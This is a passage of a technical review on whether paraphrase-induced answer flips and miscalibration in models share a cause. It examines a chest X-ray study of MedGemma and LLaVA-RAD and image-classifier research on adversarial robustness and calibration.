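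They used correctness rather than confidence because low confidence can mean either that a model has trouble with the wording or that it can't solve the problem. To compare the boundary and wording accounts, however, researchers need to split the variance of the margins in the same way. The variance within questions measures the spread of the paraphrase shifts, and the variance between questions measures how much the questions' average margins differ. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 2 logits and the average margins one of 4, wording accounts for 4/(4 + 16), or 20%, of the variance.

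That percentage doesn't show whether the shifts are moderate on every question or very large on a few. Researchers would also need to calculate how many flips to expect at each margin if the shifts had the same spread on every question, then compare that with the observed number. More flips than expected at large margins would support the wording account.

The measured effect of paraphrasing depends on the choice of wordings and measurements. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined Qwen2-7B's internal representations of right and wrong answers to 817 questions, and attributed only 5.4% of the variance to phrasing. But the study's design favoured a small effect, because the rewordings only added stock openings such as "Simply put", and the analysis covered only directions selected to separate right answers from wrong ones.

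### Changing one quantity at a time

Matching and variance splits can't rule out an unmeasured cause, so the strongest tests change one quantity and hold the others fixed. Temperature scaling, for example, changes only the logit scale.

Researchers can reduce the shifts that rewording causes by training a model for consistency or by intervening on a feature inside it, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did with MedGemma. If the margins and accuracy stay the same, flips should become rarer. Calibration error should not change if the shifts cause only flips. But if the model is overconfident because a single wording gives a noisy reading of a well-calibrated average margin, calibration error should fall too.

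Prompts with similar accuracy can also have very different flip rates, as *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) reports for Llama 3 70B on a task with medical records. Measuring confidence under each prompt would test whether calibration error changes along with the flip rate.

The margin is the hardest quantity to isolate. Adding a constant to every margin moves some questions towards the boundary without changing the shifts, but it also changes confidence without adding knowledge, which can create calibration error by itself. Fading the relevant part of an image would lower the margin more naturally but also make the question harder.

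Researchers can vary a question's margin while keeping its difficulty and wording fixed by training the same model several times from different random starting points. They can then compare runs in which the question has a small margin with runs in which it has a large one. If difficulty alone caused the calibration error, the model should be no more overconfident in the small-margin runs than in the large-margin runs.

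### A direct test of the boundary account

A study could combine these methods as follows.

1. Draw several thousand yes/no questions at random, without selecting for flips or small margins. Have people write and check at least ten paraphrases of each. Srikanth and colleagues found that RoBERTa was less consistent on human paraphrases than on automatic ones in three of their four sets.
2. Record the margin for the original question and every paraphrase. Use half of the paraphrases to estimate the average margin and the other half to identify flips.
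3. Fit one temperature on separate questions. Then compare confidence with accuracy for flipping and stable questions, treating "Yes" and "No" answers separately.
4. Match flipping and stable questions on their average margins and repeat the comparison. If a difference remains, match them on difficulty as well, measured by how often other models get each question wrong.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on several training runs of the same model.

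If step 3 shows that the model is no more overconfident on questions whose answers flip than on the others, the boundary account fails, even if entropy predicts flips well. If the model is more overconfident on them, and matching on margins removes the difference, the result supports the account. Difficulty could produce the same result if it acted only through the margin, and the repeated training runs would show whether the margin matters when difficulty is fixed. If the difference remains after matching on margins but disappears after matching on difficulty, difficulty is the better candidate for a common cause.

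## What the chest X-ray study found

The entropy study by Sadanandan and Behzadan is the most direct attempt to link calibration error and flips in medical models. Its two versions make different claims and report very different numbers. The first, from April 2026, claimed that the two failures share a cause and described uncertainty and paraphrase sensitivity as "two views of the same phenomenon". The revision drops that claim. It treats the relation between small margins and flips as a consequence of how a yes/no model works, and measures only how strong the relation is.

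### The revised experiment

The main model is MedGemma-4B with a LoRA adapter in layers 15–19. Sadanandan and Behzadan had reduced flips with this kind of adapter in their earlier study. They trained five of these adapters from different random starting points, each on 2,000 yes/no questions from MIMIC-CXR. They tested the adapters on 196 other MIMIC-CXR questions and on 861 questions from PadChest, which comes from a hospital not represented in the adapters' training data. Each PadChest question has about five paraphrases from PSF-Med, the benchmark that Sadanandan and Behzadan built with the help of a language model.

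For each question, they calculated entropy from one run on the original wording, then ran the paraphrases to see whether any of them changed the answer. They also measured accuracy and ECE for MedGemma without an adapter, for an adapter in all 34 layers, and for an ensemble that averages the probabilities of the five adapters:

| Model | Accuracy, PadChest | ECE, PadChest | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | ECE, MIMIC-CXR |
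|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma without adapter | 78.7% | 15.9% | 84.7% | 14.5% |
| Adapter in layers 15–19 | 91.4% | 11.1% | 80.6% | 10.9% |
| Adapter in all layers | 66.2% | 26.9% | 84.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of five adapters | 72.6% | 7.8% | 85.7% | 9.2% |

On PadChest, the ensemble has a lower ECE than the single adapter even though it is wrong three times as often. The single adapter is right 91.4% of the time, but a model that always says "Yes" would be right about 81% of the time if the answer key is the one used in *Consistent but Dangerous*. MedGemma without an adapter would then do slightly worse than always saying "Yes".

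### How well entropy predicted flips

Without an adapter, MedGemma flipped on 74% of the PadChest questions. With the adapter, it flipped on 114 of the 861, or 13.2%. The questions that flipped had about 0.17 nats more entropy than the stable ones (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), which is about the difference between an answer at 90% confidence and one at 80%. Entropy predicted the flips with an AUROC of 0.823 on PadChest (95% confidence interval 0.778 to 0.864) and 0.821 on MIMIC-CXR.

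The result doesn't depend on a single training run. Across the five adapters, the flip AUROC was 0.828, with a spread of 0.021, although accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92%. We would expect flip AUROC to vary little with accuracy, because it is computed without the correct answers.

Nor does the result depend on doubtful paraphrases. Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the test under three definitions of a flip:

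| Rewordings counted | Number of rewordings | Questions that flip | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,501 + 750 others = 4,251 | 114 | 0.823 |
| Those that keep the clinical operator | 3,501 | 107 | 0.827 |
| Those that also avoid reversing yes and no | 3,394 | 104 | 0.826 |

Only ten of the 114 flips depended on the rewordings that the strictest definition excludes. However, rule-based labels determine which rewordings belong to each group, so a doubtful paraphrase that the rules miss remains in all three groups.

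LLaVA-RAD-7B, which has a different design, gave similar results with its own adapter. Entropy predicted its flips with an AUROC of 0.83 on 732 PadChest questions and 0.905 on 167 MIMIC-CXR questions. The sets are smaller because 15% of the questions were used to fit a temperature.

These AUROCs all come from models trained to ignore wording. The revision's main text gives no AUROC for MedGemma without an adapter, which flips on 74% of the questions. As with FlipLens, the margin may predict flips well partly because training has removed most of the large shifts that would flip confident answers.

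### One threshold for errors and flips

A single entropy threshold reduced both errors and flips. When the adapter answered only the 80% of PadChest questions with the lowest entropy, its error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3% and its flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%. (The starting flip rate of 12.1% matches the strictest definition rather than the 13.2% for all rewordings.)

The threshold sets aside about 172 questions, which contain roughly 51 of the 74 errors and 65 of the 104 flips. A hospital that sent those questions to a radiologist would catch about 69% of the errors and 63% of the flips, compared with 20% of each if it chose 172 questions at random. According to the study's abstract, one run of the model flags the contradictory answers, but at this threshold the hospital would still accept about 39 answers that change under rewording, more than a third of the flips.

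A stricter threshold catches more of them. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose one using a random half of the PadChest questions, applied it to the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times. The accepted answers had an error rate of 0.6% and a flip rate of 1.6%, but the model answered only 21% of the questions.

Running the model several times didn't improve the screen on PadChest. Low confidence in a single run identified errors with an AUROC of 0.862. Ten runs with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter, gave 0.856. The random changes were so small that the ten answers hardly differed. The ensemble reached only 0.751 on PadChest, although it was better than the single adapter on every reported calibration and accuracy measure on MIMIC-CXR.

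The threshold is useful whatever causes the two failures. But even a perfectly calibrated model would show both reductions, so the reductions aren't evidence that flips are connected to calibration error.

### The calibration error was partly underconfidence

Temperature scaling reduced the adapter's ECE on PadChest from 11.1% to 3.6% without changing any flips. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first figure covers all 861 questions and the second covers only the 732 not used to fit the temperature. This difference also explains why accuracy appears to fall from 91.4% to 91.0%.

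The boundary account is about overconfidence, but ECE doesn't record direction. The adapter's low error rate reveals something about the direction anyway. In any bin where the model is overconfident, the gap is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the gap is at most 100% minus the accuracy, which is the error rate in that bin. Adding up the overconfident bins, each weighted by its share of the answers, gives

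total overconfidence ≤ sum over those bins of (share of answers × error rate) ≤ 8.6%

The last step holds because some of the bins can't contain more errors than all of them combined. Overconfidence can therefore account for at most 8.6 points of the 11.1-point ECE. At least 2.5 points must come from bins where the adapter was right more often than its confidence implied.

The true amount of underconfidence is probably much larger. Overconfidence could reach 8.6 points only if every error fell in a bin where the adapter was 100% confident, but its errors tended to have low confidence. The success of temperature scaling also suggests that the adapter was mostly underconfident. A single temperature either raises every confidence or lowers every confidence. If it had lowered them, underconfidence would have grown, yet only 3.6 points of ECE remained afterwards. Underconfidence would then have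 made up at most 3.6 of the original 11.1 points, leaving at least 7.5 for overconfidence, which is close to the 8.6-point maximum. It seems more likely that the temperature raised the adapter's confidence. If all of the calibration error was underconfidence, the adapter's average confidence was about 80%, compared with an accuracy of 91%.

A model that is underconfident overall can still be overconfident on the questions whose answers flip, but the revision's main text doesn't compare confidence with accuracy separately for flipping and stable questions. The entropy gap shows only that confidence is lower on flipping questions, not that it is too high.

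Going by the published thresholds, the adapter could answer 88.5% of the PadChest questions with an error rate of 5%. The remaining questions, about 99 with the lowest confidence, include about 36 errors, so the adapter was right on roughly 64% of them. It would be overconfident on these only if its average confidence were above 64%, which is high for the least confident answers of a model that seems to be underconfident in general.

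Sadanandan and Behzadan say their code and analysis-ready results are public, so someone else could probably calculate the missing figures. With 114 flipping questions, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy would extend about nine percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to detect a large difference in overconfidence but not a small one.

### How the two versions differ

The PadChest results changed so much between the versions that they describe almost different models:

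| Measure on PadChest | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without adapter | 42.3% | 78.7% |
| ECE without adapter | 44.2% | 15.9% |
| Flip rate without adapter | 81.7% | 74% |
| Accuracy with adapter | 71.7% | 91.4% |
| ECE with adapter | 5.5% | 11.1% |
| Flip rate with adapter | 43.5% | 13.2% |
| Flip AUROC with adapter | 0.711 | 0.823 |
| Accuracy of the ensemble | 34.2% | 72.6% |

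The first version is also not fully consistent internally, since another of its tables gives the adapter's ECE as 6.1%. Between the versions, the adapter's flip rate fell by more than two thirds, while its ECE nearly doubled whichever figure is used. Too much else changed for this to count as an experiment, but we would not expect this result if the two failures were closely linked.

One possible reason is how the images were processed. According to the revision, PadChest images are 16-bit, which allows 65,536 shades of grey, while the model's image encoder takes 8-bit images, which have 256. The revised study therefore "windows" each image, spreading the range between its 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of brightness over the 256 shades. Without this step, conversion can leave much of an X-ray nearly black or nearly white. The first version's implementation appendix doesn't mention windowing.

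The results on MIMIC-CXR are consistent with a fault that affected only PadChest. On MIMIC-CXR, the adapter's Brier score went from 0.132 to 0.127 and its flip AUROC from 0.807 to 0.821. These changes are small given that the test set had doubled from 98 questions to 196. If new adapters or a new training method had caused the improvement on PadChest, we might expect larger changes on MIMIC-CXR. This evidence is circumstantial, and the revision's main text doesn't explain why the numbers changed.

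In a protocol file published with its leaderboard, SAIL Lab (2026) lists the same kind of windowing, described as "16-bit-safe", and discloses that earlier scripts for that project had recorded "yes" as the correct answer to every question. Neither statement concerns the entropy study. Such an answer key could change accuracy and ECE but not flips, so it couldn't have caused the drop in the flip rate. It also doesn't fit the first version's results for LLaVA-RAD, which answered "Yes" to 99.3% of the PadChest questions and so would have scored 99.3% with that key, rather than the reported 82.7%.

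The cause, whatever it was, may also have affected *Consistent but Dangerous*. Its PadChest flip rates for MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad, each with and without an adapter, match those in the first version of the entropy study to within 0.1 points. If a fault in the images produced those rates, the paper's findings about "dangerous" answers on PadChest may also need to be recalculated.

### Overconfidence near the boundary in the first version

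The first version's numbers are less trustworthy, but it published enough detail to compare confidence with accuracy near the decision boundary. Its appendix lists the error rate and flip rate among the most confident 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of the adapter's answers, along with the entropy threshold for each group. Subtracting each group from the next gives the rates within each band, and the thresholds can be converted into confidences. In fifths, the results are:

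| PadChest answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident fifth | above 89% | 95% | 26% |
| Second fifth | 78–89% | 84% | 27% |
| Third fifth | 68–78% | 69% | 41% |
| Fourth fifth | 59–68% | 65% | 47% |
| Least confident fifth | 50–59% | 45% | 77% |

In the first four fifths of the questions, accuracy was close to confidence. In the last fifth, the adapter was overconfident, and nearly all of the excess confidence came from the half closest to the boundary. On those 86 questions, its confidence was between 50% and 53%, but it answered only about 33% correctly, and 86% of its answers flipped. The calibration error and the flips occurred together near the boundary, as the boundary account predicts.

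But closeness to the boundary can't explain an accuracy of 33%. A model that guesses at random is right half the time on average, and random shifts from wording can't push it below that. To be wrong on two thirds of the questions, it has to favour the wrong answer consistently. Since about 81% of the correct answers are "Yes", the adapter probably answered many of these questions "No" by a tiny margin. Its boundary would then be in the wrong place, giving it the preference for one answer that can make calibration error and flips coincide without a common cause. The pattern seems weaker in the revision, where the adapter was right on about 64% of its least confident answers.

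The table also contains evidence for the wording account. About one question in four flipped in each of the two most confident fifths, so above a confidence of 78%, a larger margin did not reduce flips further. In the revision, only 1.6% of the most confident fifth flipped. If the first version's X-rays were badly converted, the model may have had little information except the question, and so reacted more strongly to its wording.

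In the first version, Sadanandan and Behzadan offered another result as confirmation of the boundary account. The margins of flipping questions varied more across paraphrases than the margins of stable questions. But greater variation means larger paraphrase shifts, not smaller original margins, so the result fits the wording account better.

They also added noise, blur and other defects to the X-rays. The faintest noise raised the adapter's ECE from 6.1% to 17.6%, whereas stronger noise raised it to only 7–8%. The researchers suggested that faint noise changes the model's confidence without changing its predictions. If so, an image defect could cause calibration error without causing flips.

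Another of the study's measures makes this doubtful. It is the share of all questions that the model would answer and get wrong, averaged over every possible confidence threshold, and it rose from 0.091 to 0.186 under faint noise. At the original error rate of 28.3%, accepting answers in random order would give about 0.14. The noise therefore either made the model wrong more often or made it more confident in its errors than in its correct answers. The first is more likely, and it would mean that many predictions did change.

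### Two cases where entropy failed

For the ensemble in the first version, entropy was usually higher on stable questions than on questions whose answers flipped (AUROC 0.377). The main reason is that the entropy came from the average of five adapters, while the flips came from a single adapter.

Averaging the adapters' probabilities can reverse which of two questions has the higher uncertainty. Suppose one adapter gives "Yes" a probability of 90% on the first question and 52% on the second, and the other four adapters give it 20% on both. The first adapter is more likely to flip on the second question, where it is near the boundary. But the ensemble's probability of "Yes" is 34% on the first question and 26% on the second, so its entropy is higher on the first, where that adapter is stable. Something like this may have happened often, because the first version reports that four of the five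 adapters were right on only 21% to 45% of the PadChest questions, and the other on 79%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then matched the flip labels to the ensemble, and the AUROC rose to 0.636, but the matching was incomplete. They compared the ensemble's answer to the original question with the single adapter's answers to the paraphrases, so a "flip" could mean that the wording had changed the answer or that the two models already disagreed on the original question. By this definition, 69.9% of the questions flipped. A clean test would run all five adapters on every paraphrase and average their outputs for each one. The inverted AUROC is therefore weak evidence against the boundary account, which relates a model's margin to its own flips.

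The second failure is harder to dismiss. For MedGemma without an adapter on MIMIC-CXR, entropy predicted flips hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.518, even though the model flipped on 42.9% of the questions. Average entropy was 0.153 for questions that flipped and 0.059 for stable ones. A single answer with an entropy of 0.153 would have a confidence of about 96%, and one with an entropy of 0.059 would have a confidence of about 99%.

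The averages differ but the AUROC is near chance, so a few flips probably had high entropy and most were about as confident as the stable answers. The wording account predicts this pattern, and it appears here in the model that clinicians would download. The estimate is imprecise because there were 98 questions, and the AUROC could plausibly be from about 0.40 to 0.63. On the first version's PadChest questions, the same model had an AUROC of 0.593. After adapter training, the two AUROCs rose to 0.807 and 0.711.

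### A model that nearly always says yes

LLaVA-RAD without an adapter had the highest flip AUROC in the revision, 0.95, but it answered "Yes" to 89.6% of the PadChest questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore discount the result and rely on the version with the adapter.

Flips are easy to predict in a one-sided model. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to all 100 questions in a test, with margins above 2 on 97 of them and below 0.5 on the other three. If no paraphrase moves a margin by more than 1, only those three answers can flip. If all three flip, entropy separates flips from stable answers perfectly and the AUROC is 1, even though the model never reports that a finding is absent when asked the original questions.

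A high AUROC is also less useful than it seems when flips are rare. In the first version, LLaVA-RAD flipped on 1.5% of the PadChest questions and the AUROC was 0.928. Even if a hospital caught every flip by setting aside the least confident tenth of the answers, about 85% of the answers it set aside would be stable. That AUROC is also based on just 11 flips, so one or two unusual questions could change it noticeably.

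LLaVA-RAD's margins were more informative than its answers. In the first version, low confidence identified its errors on PadChest with an AUROC of 0.953. The model answered "Yes" to almost everything, so almost all its errors were on questions whose correct answer was "No". Its margins therefore tended to be smaller on those questions, whether because of the X-ray or the finding named in the question, but they were seldom small enough to change the answer. Moving the boundary could correct many of these errors, but it would also bring more questions close to the boundary, where their answers could flip. The low flip rate is thus partly a result of a badly placed boundary.

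### The limits of the evidence

The revision covers only yes/no questions about whether a finding is present on a chest X-ray, and only one move from one hospital's data to another's. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't claim that the chance of a flip always rises with entropy. They note that the MIMIC-CXR test questions share images with the training questions, which may have raised accuracy there. They expect this to matter less for the link between entropy and flips, because the adapters were not trained on the paraphrases. Their ensemble averages five adapters that differ only in their random starting points, so a different design might do better.

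Another weakness is that a language model wrote the paraphrases, and the study hasn't tested rewordings that people wrote independently. Clinicians audited a sample of PSF-Med, but only 28 of the 861 PadChest questions have a rewording that a clinician reviewed individually.

The flip rates also don't apply to ordinary questions, because the 861 questions come from a bank with an unusually high share of flips. If MedGemma flips on 74% of them, at least 15% of the question-paraphrase pairs must disagree, even if only one paraphrase changes the answer to each question that flips. The true rate is probably well above that, since some questions will flip under several paraphrases. SAIL Lab reports 13.4% for the same model on all 36,244 PadChest pairs in its yes/no collection. A hospital that used the study's threshold on its own questions could see a different balance of errors, flips and rejected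 answers, and the revision recommends recalibrating the threshold at each site.

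## What image classifiers show about instability and calibration

The revised chest X-ray study doesn't show whether its models were more overconfident on the questions whose answers flipped. Researchers have come closer to answering this for image classifiers, because they can estimate how much a picture must change before the classifier labels it differently. Classifiers were usually more overconfident about pictures whose labels were easy to change, as the boundary account predicts. But general overconfidence could produce much of the same pattern.

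### Calibration for fragile and stable pictures

*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimated the smallest change to each test picture that would alter the label the network gives it. The size of that change is the picture's distance from the decision boundary, measured in the input instead of the logits. Qin, Wang and colleagues split the pictures into ten equal-sized groups by distance and compared average confidence with accuracy in each group. Their networks were right on 91.4% of CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), 79.2% of CIFAR-100 and 77.7% of ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

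Confidence and accuracy both rose with distance, and confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. In general, calibration error was largest for fragile pictures and close to zero for the most stable ones. ImageNet was a partial exception, because the network was fairly well calibrated on the most fragile tenth of pictures. Qin and colleagues suggest that its larger training set may have reduced overfitting. A network can be well calibrated on fragile pictures because, as *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* notes, small shifts near a threshold can change individual decisions without making overall calibration worse.

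This comparison tests the boundary account's third prediction, but an overconfident classifier would tend to show the same pattern whether or not the account is correct. As with the chest X-ray adapter, overconfidence can't exceed the error rate. If a classifier is right on 99% of the most stable pictures and 60% of the fragile ones, it can be overconfident by at most 1 percentage point on the stable pictures and 40 on the fragile ones. A classifier that was 100% confident about everything would be most overconfident about fragile pictures simply because it was wrong about them most often.

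Temperature scaling before the comparison would remove much of any general overconfidence. Qin and colleagues' main comparison by group includes the original network and two trained with softened labels, but not a temperature-scaled one. They also didn't match the groups on confidence, so we can't tell from their result whether fragility matters once the margin is fixed. The grouping diagram, a chart Lane describes, would allow a comparison at similar confidence. It splits the inputs in each confidence bin into two groups, which could be the fragile and the stable pictures, and plots each group's accuracy.

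Qin and colleagues also trained each network several times and found that its predicted probabilities varied more between runs for fragile pictures. Part of this difference follows from the sigmoid function. In a yes/no model, adding one logit to a margin of zero raises confidence from 50% to 73%, but adding one to a margin of 4 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

### Softer labels for fragile pictures

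Qin and colleagues used their finding to design a training method. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the correct class to 1. Label smoothing lowers this target slightly and spreads the difference over all the classes, which discourages extreme confidence. Their method gives each of ten groups of training pictures, sorted by fragility, its own target. After each pass through the training data, it updates the target:

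new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy)

Confidence and accuracy come from the matching group of held-out pictures, and α sets the size of the step. With α = 0.1, a group with 85% confidence and 75% accuracy would have its target lowered from 1.00 to 0.99. These are the resulting ECEs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
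| Label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| Adaptive smoothing, one target for all pictures | 1.23% | 2.65% |
| Adaptive smoothing, separate targets by fragility | 0.64% | 2.27% |

Sorting by fragility lowered ECE by a further 0.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.38 points on CIFAR-100, although the CIFAR-100 difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs. A single temperature removed about two thirds of the original ECE on CIFAR-10 but only 30% on CIFAR-100, which means that much of the CIFAR-100 network's calibration error did not come from the overall scale of its logits. But smoothing that did not use fragility also removed most of that error.

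Sorting helped more when the researchers degraded the test pictures with noise, blur and similar defects. Average ECE on degraded CIFAR-10 pictures was 9.6% with one target and 6.4% with separate targets. On degraded ImageNet pictures, the averages were 8.0% and 6.9%, respectively.

Fragility therefore helps predict where a network will be overconfident, but closeness to the decision boundary may not be the reason. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which fragile pictures were often unusual examples of their class, so grouping pictures by fragility may partly group them by difficulty. Sorting the training pictures by another measure of difficulty would show whether fragility adds any predictive information. Their method also works by correcting confidence, and it can succeed without making predicted labels harder to change.

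### When the margin doesn't match the distance

The studies of medical models measure closeness to the boundary by the output margin, whereas Qin and colleagues measured it by distance in the input. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested how well the two measures agree. They call a classifier margin-consistent if margin and distance rank pictures in the same order. They proved that a classifier must be margin-consistent for a threshold on the margin to separate fragile pictures from stable ones perfectly wherever the researcher draws the line between them.

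To measure it, they recorded the gap between the two highest logits for 10,000 test pictures and estimated each picture's distance from the boundary. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of pictures that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship. The rankings agree on 64% of pairs when tau is 0.28 and about 93% when it is 0.85.

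Ngnawé and colleagues counted a picture as fragile if changing its pixel values by at most 3% of the full range could alter its label. Of the 32 classifiers in their main comparison, 30 had a tau between 0.68 and 0.85. The other two had taus of 0.28 and 0.43, and for them the margin was poor at identifying fragile pictures. To catch 95% of the fragile pictures, a user of either of these two would also have to set aside about 83% of the stable ones, compared with 12% to 33% for the other 30 classifiers.

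Both exceptions were trained with methods that try to directly increase the distance between pictures and the boundary. Two classifiers are too few to show that such training causes the mismatch. If it does, training could make labels harder to change without a matching change in the margins, and calibration might not improve. That would be a problem for the boundary account's fourth prediction, that training that widens margins reduces both failures.

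The two classifiers' internal features still contained information about distance. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network on those features to predict distance, tau rose to 0.57 for one classifier and 0.62 for the other.

Limiting how fast the logits can change doesn't guarantee margin consistency either. If the margin can change by at most 10 logits per unit of distance, pictures at distances of 1 and 2 from the decision boundary can have margins of up to 10 and 20. Margins of 8 and 3 would be within those limits, but the picture closer to the boundary would have the larger margin.

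All 32 classifiers were trained with methods meant to make their labels harder to change. In an ordinary classifier, nearly every picture is fragile by this standard, so these results don't carry over directly to the networks that Qin and colleagues tested. Average confidence in those networks rose with distance, so margin and distance probably agreed roughly. But averages over a tenth of a dataset can hide many individual mismatches.

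A mismatch could help explain overconfidence, because a picture close to the boundary in input space may have a large margin and hence high confidence. It would also undermine using a single threshold on the margin, because such pictures would pass it. Ngnawé and colleagues add that even a perfect measure of fragility can't be used to tell whether a label is right, since a fragile picture may lie on either side of the boundary.

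### Whether robust training reduces overconfidence

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered to cause mistakes, tends to increase the distance between images and the decision boundary. If the boundary account is right, adversarial training should also reduce calibration error, as long as accuracy rises as much as confidence.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust classifiers, mostly for CIFAR-10, with ordinarily trained classifiers of the same designs. They conclude that the robust classifiers were consistently less overconfident, even on unaltered pictures. But they define overconfidence as average confidence on wrong answers, which can be high even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. For example, if such a classifier gives half its answers at 90% confidence and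 half at 60%, its average confidence on its errors is 66%.

Grabinski and colleagues also report an average ECE on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures of 0.67 for the ordinary classifiers and 0.19 for the robust ones. The 0.67 can't be ECE in the usual sense. Almost all of the ordinary classifiers were right on 85% to 96% of the pictures, so overconfidence could add at most about 0.15 to the ECE of any of these. The rest would have to come from underconfidence, but they describe these classifiers as highly confident in all their predictions. Their ECE formula covers a family of measures, some of which give extra weight to the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy, which may explain the number.

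The robust classifiers' lower confidence didn't necessarily make them better calibrated, because they were often less accurate too. One design classified 95.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training and 89.7% after a form of adversarial training. If its average confidence had fallen from 98% to 88%, it would have gone from about 3 points overconfident to about 2 points underconfident. The robust version's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.885 compared with 0.933 for the ordinary version. Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that robust classifiers aren't always better calibrated on unaltered images.

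In a larger and more recent comparison, *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet classifiers and found the opposite trend, towards higher calibration error after adversarial training. They leave this trend out of their summary of that training's effects. They note that the earlier improvement was in ResNets, a single family of designs, so the effect may depend on the network.

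Hesse and colleagues also found cases where calibration improved while robustness got worse. Training transformers on a larger dataset made them better calibrated but less robust to deliberately altered images. These results are averages over whole classifiers, so they don't show which images a classifier is overconfident about, but they are evidence against the idea that distance from the decision boundary largely determines a classifier's overall calibration.

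Measured robustness can also depend on the scale of the logits. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that temperature scaling alone made overconfident models look much less robust. Temperature scaling can't change a model's answers, so the models must have been less robust than the original tests suggested.

Small alterations to an image can greatly change a classifier's confidence without changing its label. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes an ImageNet photograph of a Samoyed dog. After one slight alteration, a classifier labels it an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence. After another within the same size limit, the classifier still gives the right label, but with only 2.3% confidence, which is possible because the remaining probability is spread over 999 other classes. A study that counted only label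 changes would miss the second alteration, even though many such cases would make a classifier severely underconfident.

A classifier that resists one kind of alteration can still be poorly calibrated under another. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained classifier performed worse when the alterations targeted its predictive entropy, and attributes this to weaknesses in its calibration.

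### Using agreement among altered copies as confidence

Instead of asking whether unstable labels are badly calibrated, researchers can use instability to set the confidence. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Calibration*, replace a classifier's stated confidence as follows:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of a picture.
2. Record the label that the classifier gives each copy.
3. Use the share of copies with each label as that label's probability.

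Tao and colleagues first made 100 copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture using random crops and mirror images, which the network had also seen in training. This reduced ECE considerably. Mild color changes reduced it further, but stronger ones lowered accuracy and raised ECE sharply. Agreement among copies therefore matches accuracy only if the changes are the right strength.

Their main results come from a cheaper version. They run the network once, add random noise to its logits 1,000 times and count how often each class has the highest logit. They choose the type and strength of the noise that give the lowest ECE on a separate set of labelled pictures. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, ECE changed as follows:

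| Dataset | Original | Temperature scaling | Consistency calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.34% | 1.38% | 0.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.52% | 5.71% | 1.25% |
| ImageNet | 3.76% | 2.09% | 1.53% |

This version doesn't test how the network responds to altered pictures. For a yes/no model with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ on each logit, the chance that the answer survives is

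Φ(|m| / (σ√2))

With noise of σ = 5 added to the logits, margins of 5 and 10 give confidences of 76% and 92%. Temperature scaling with T = 4 gives 78% and 92%. Both methods compute the new confidence from the margin alone, so adding noise to the logits gives no information about the shifts that a new crop or wording would cause.

Tao and colleagues' explanation gives the boundary account some support. Among predictions with more than 99% confidence, the gap between the two highest logits was much smaller for wrong answers than for right ones. Confidence barely reflects such differences. In a yes/no model, for example, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Among these high-confidence predictions, overconfidence was greater where the gap was smaller, although even the smaller gaps were far from zero.

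The version that alters pictures is better evidence about instability itself. Tao and colleagues used the crops and mirror images from training, so they didn't need to tune the strength of the changes against correct answers. Agreement between the copies still matched accuracy better than the original confidence did. This suggests that a label is more likely to be wrong if it changes between copies, although some of the improvement may come from a general reduction in confidence.

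Instability and error can go together for reasons other than closeness to the decision boundary. Blur, for example, removes detail, which may make a classifier more likely both to mislabel a picture and to change its label when the picture is altered. Agreement among altered copies can improve calibration whenever instability and error go together. It doesn't make the classifier more stable, because the network's weights don't change. The labels flip as often as before, even when most of the calibration error has gone.

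Tao and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data drawn from two overlapping normal distributions of the same shape, so they knew the true probability of each class. Estimates based on agreement among noisy copies had an average error of 0.3%, compared with 0.57% for the best estimate based on points with similar confidence. But this setting favors the method, because the true probability is a sigmoid function of distance from a straight boundary and agreement under noise is close to Φ(distance/σ). With a suitable σ, these two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, but they may not match this closely for photographs.

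### How image changes compare with rewording

Qin and colleagues and Ngnawé and colleagues looked for the smallest change in any direction that alters a label. Rewordings of a question are more like random changes, because the people who write them aren't looking for the worst case. For pictures, the two kinds of change have very different effects. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 numbers, and random noise moves it mostly parallel to the boundary between labels. If the boundary is flat, noise with a total length of about 55 typically moves the picture only 1 unit towards or away from it, because 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072. A small worst-case change can therefore alter a picture's label even when much larger random changes don't.

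If the decision boundary were flat, images would still have the same order of fragility under both kinds of change. Real boundaries curve, and Ngnawé and colleagues point out that two images at the same distance from the boundary may have different amounts of space around them where the classifier would give another label. Random changes would then flip one image's label more often than the other's.

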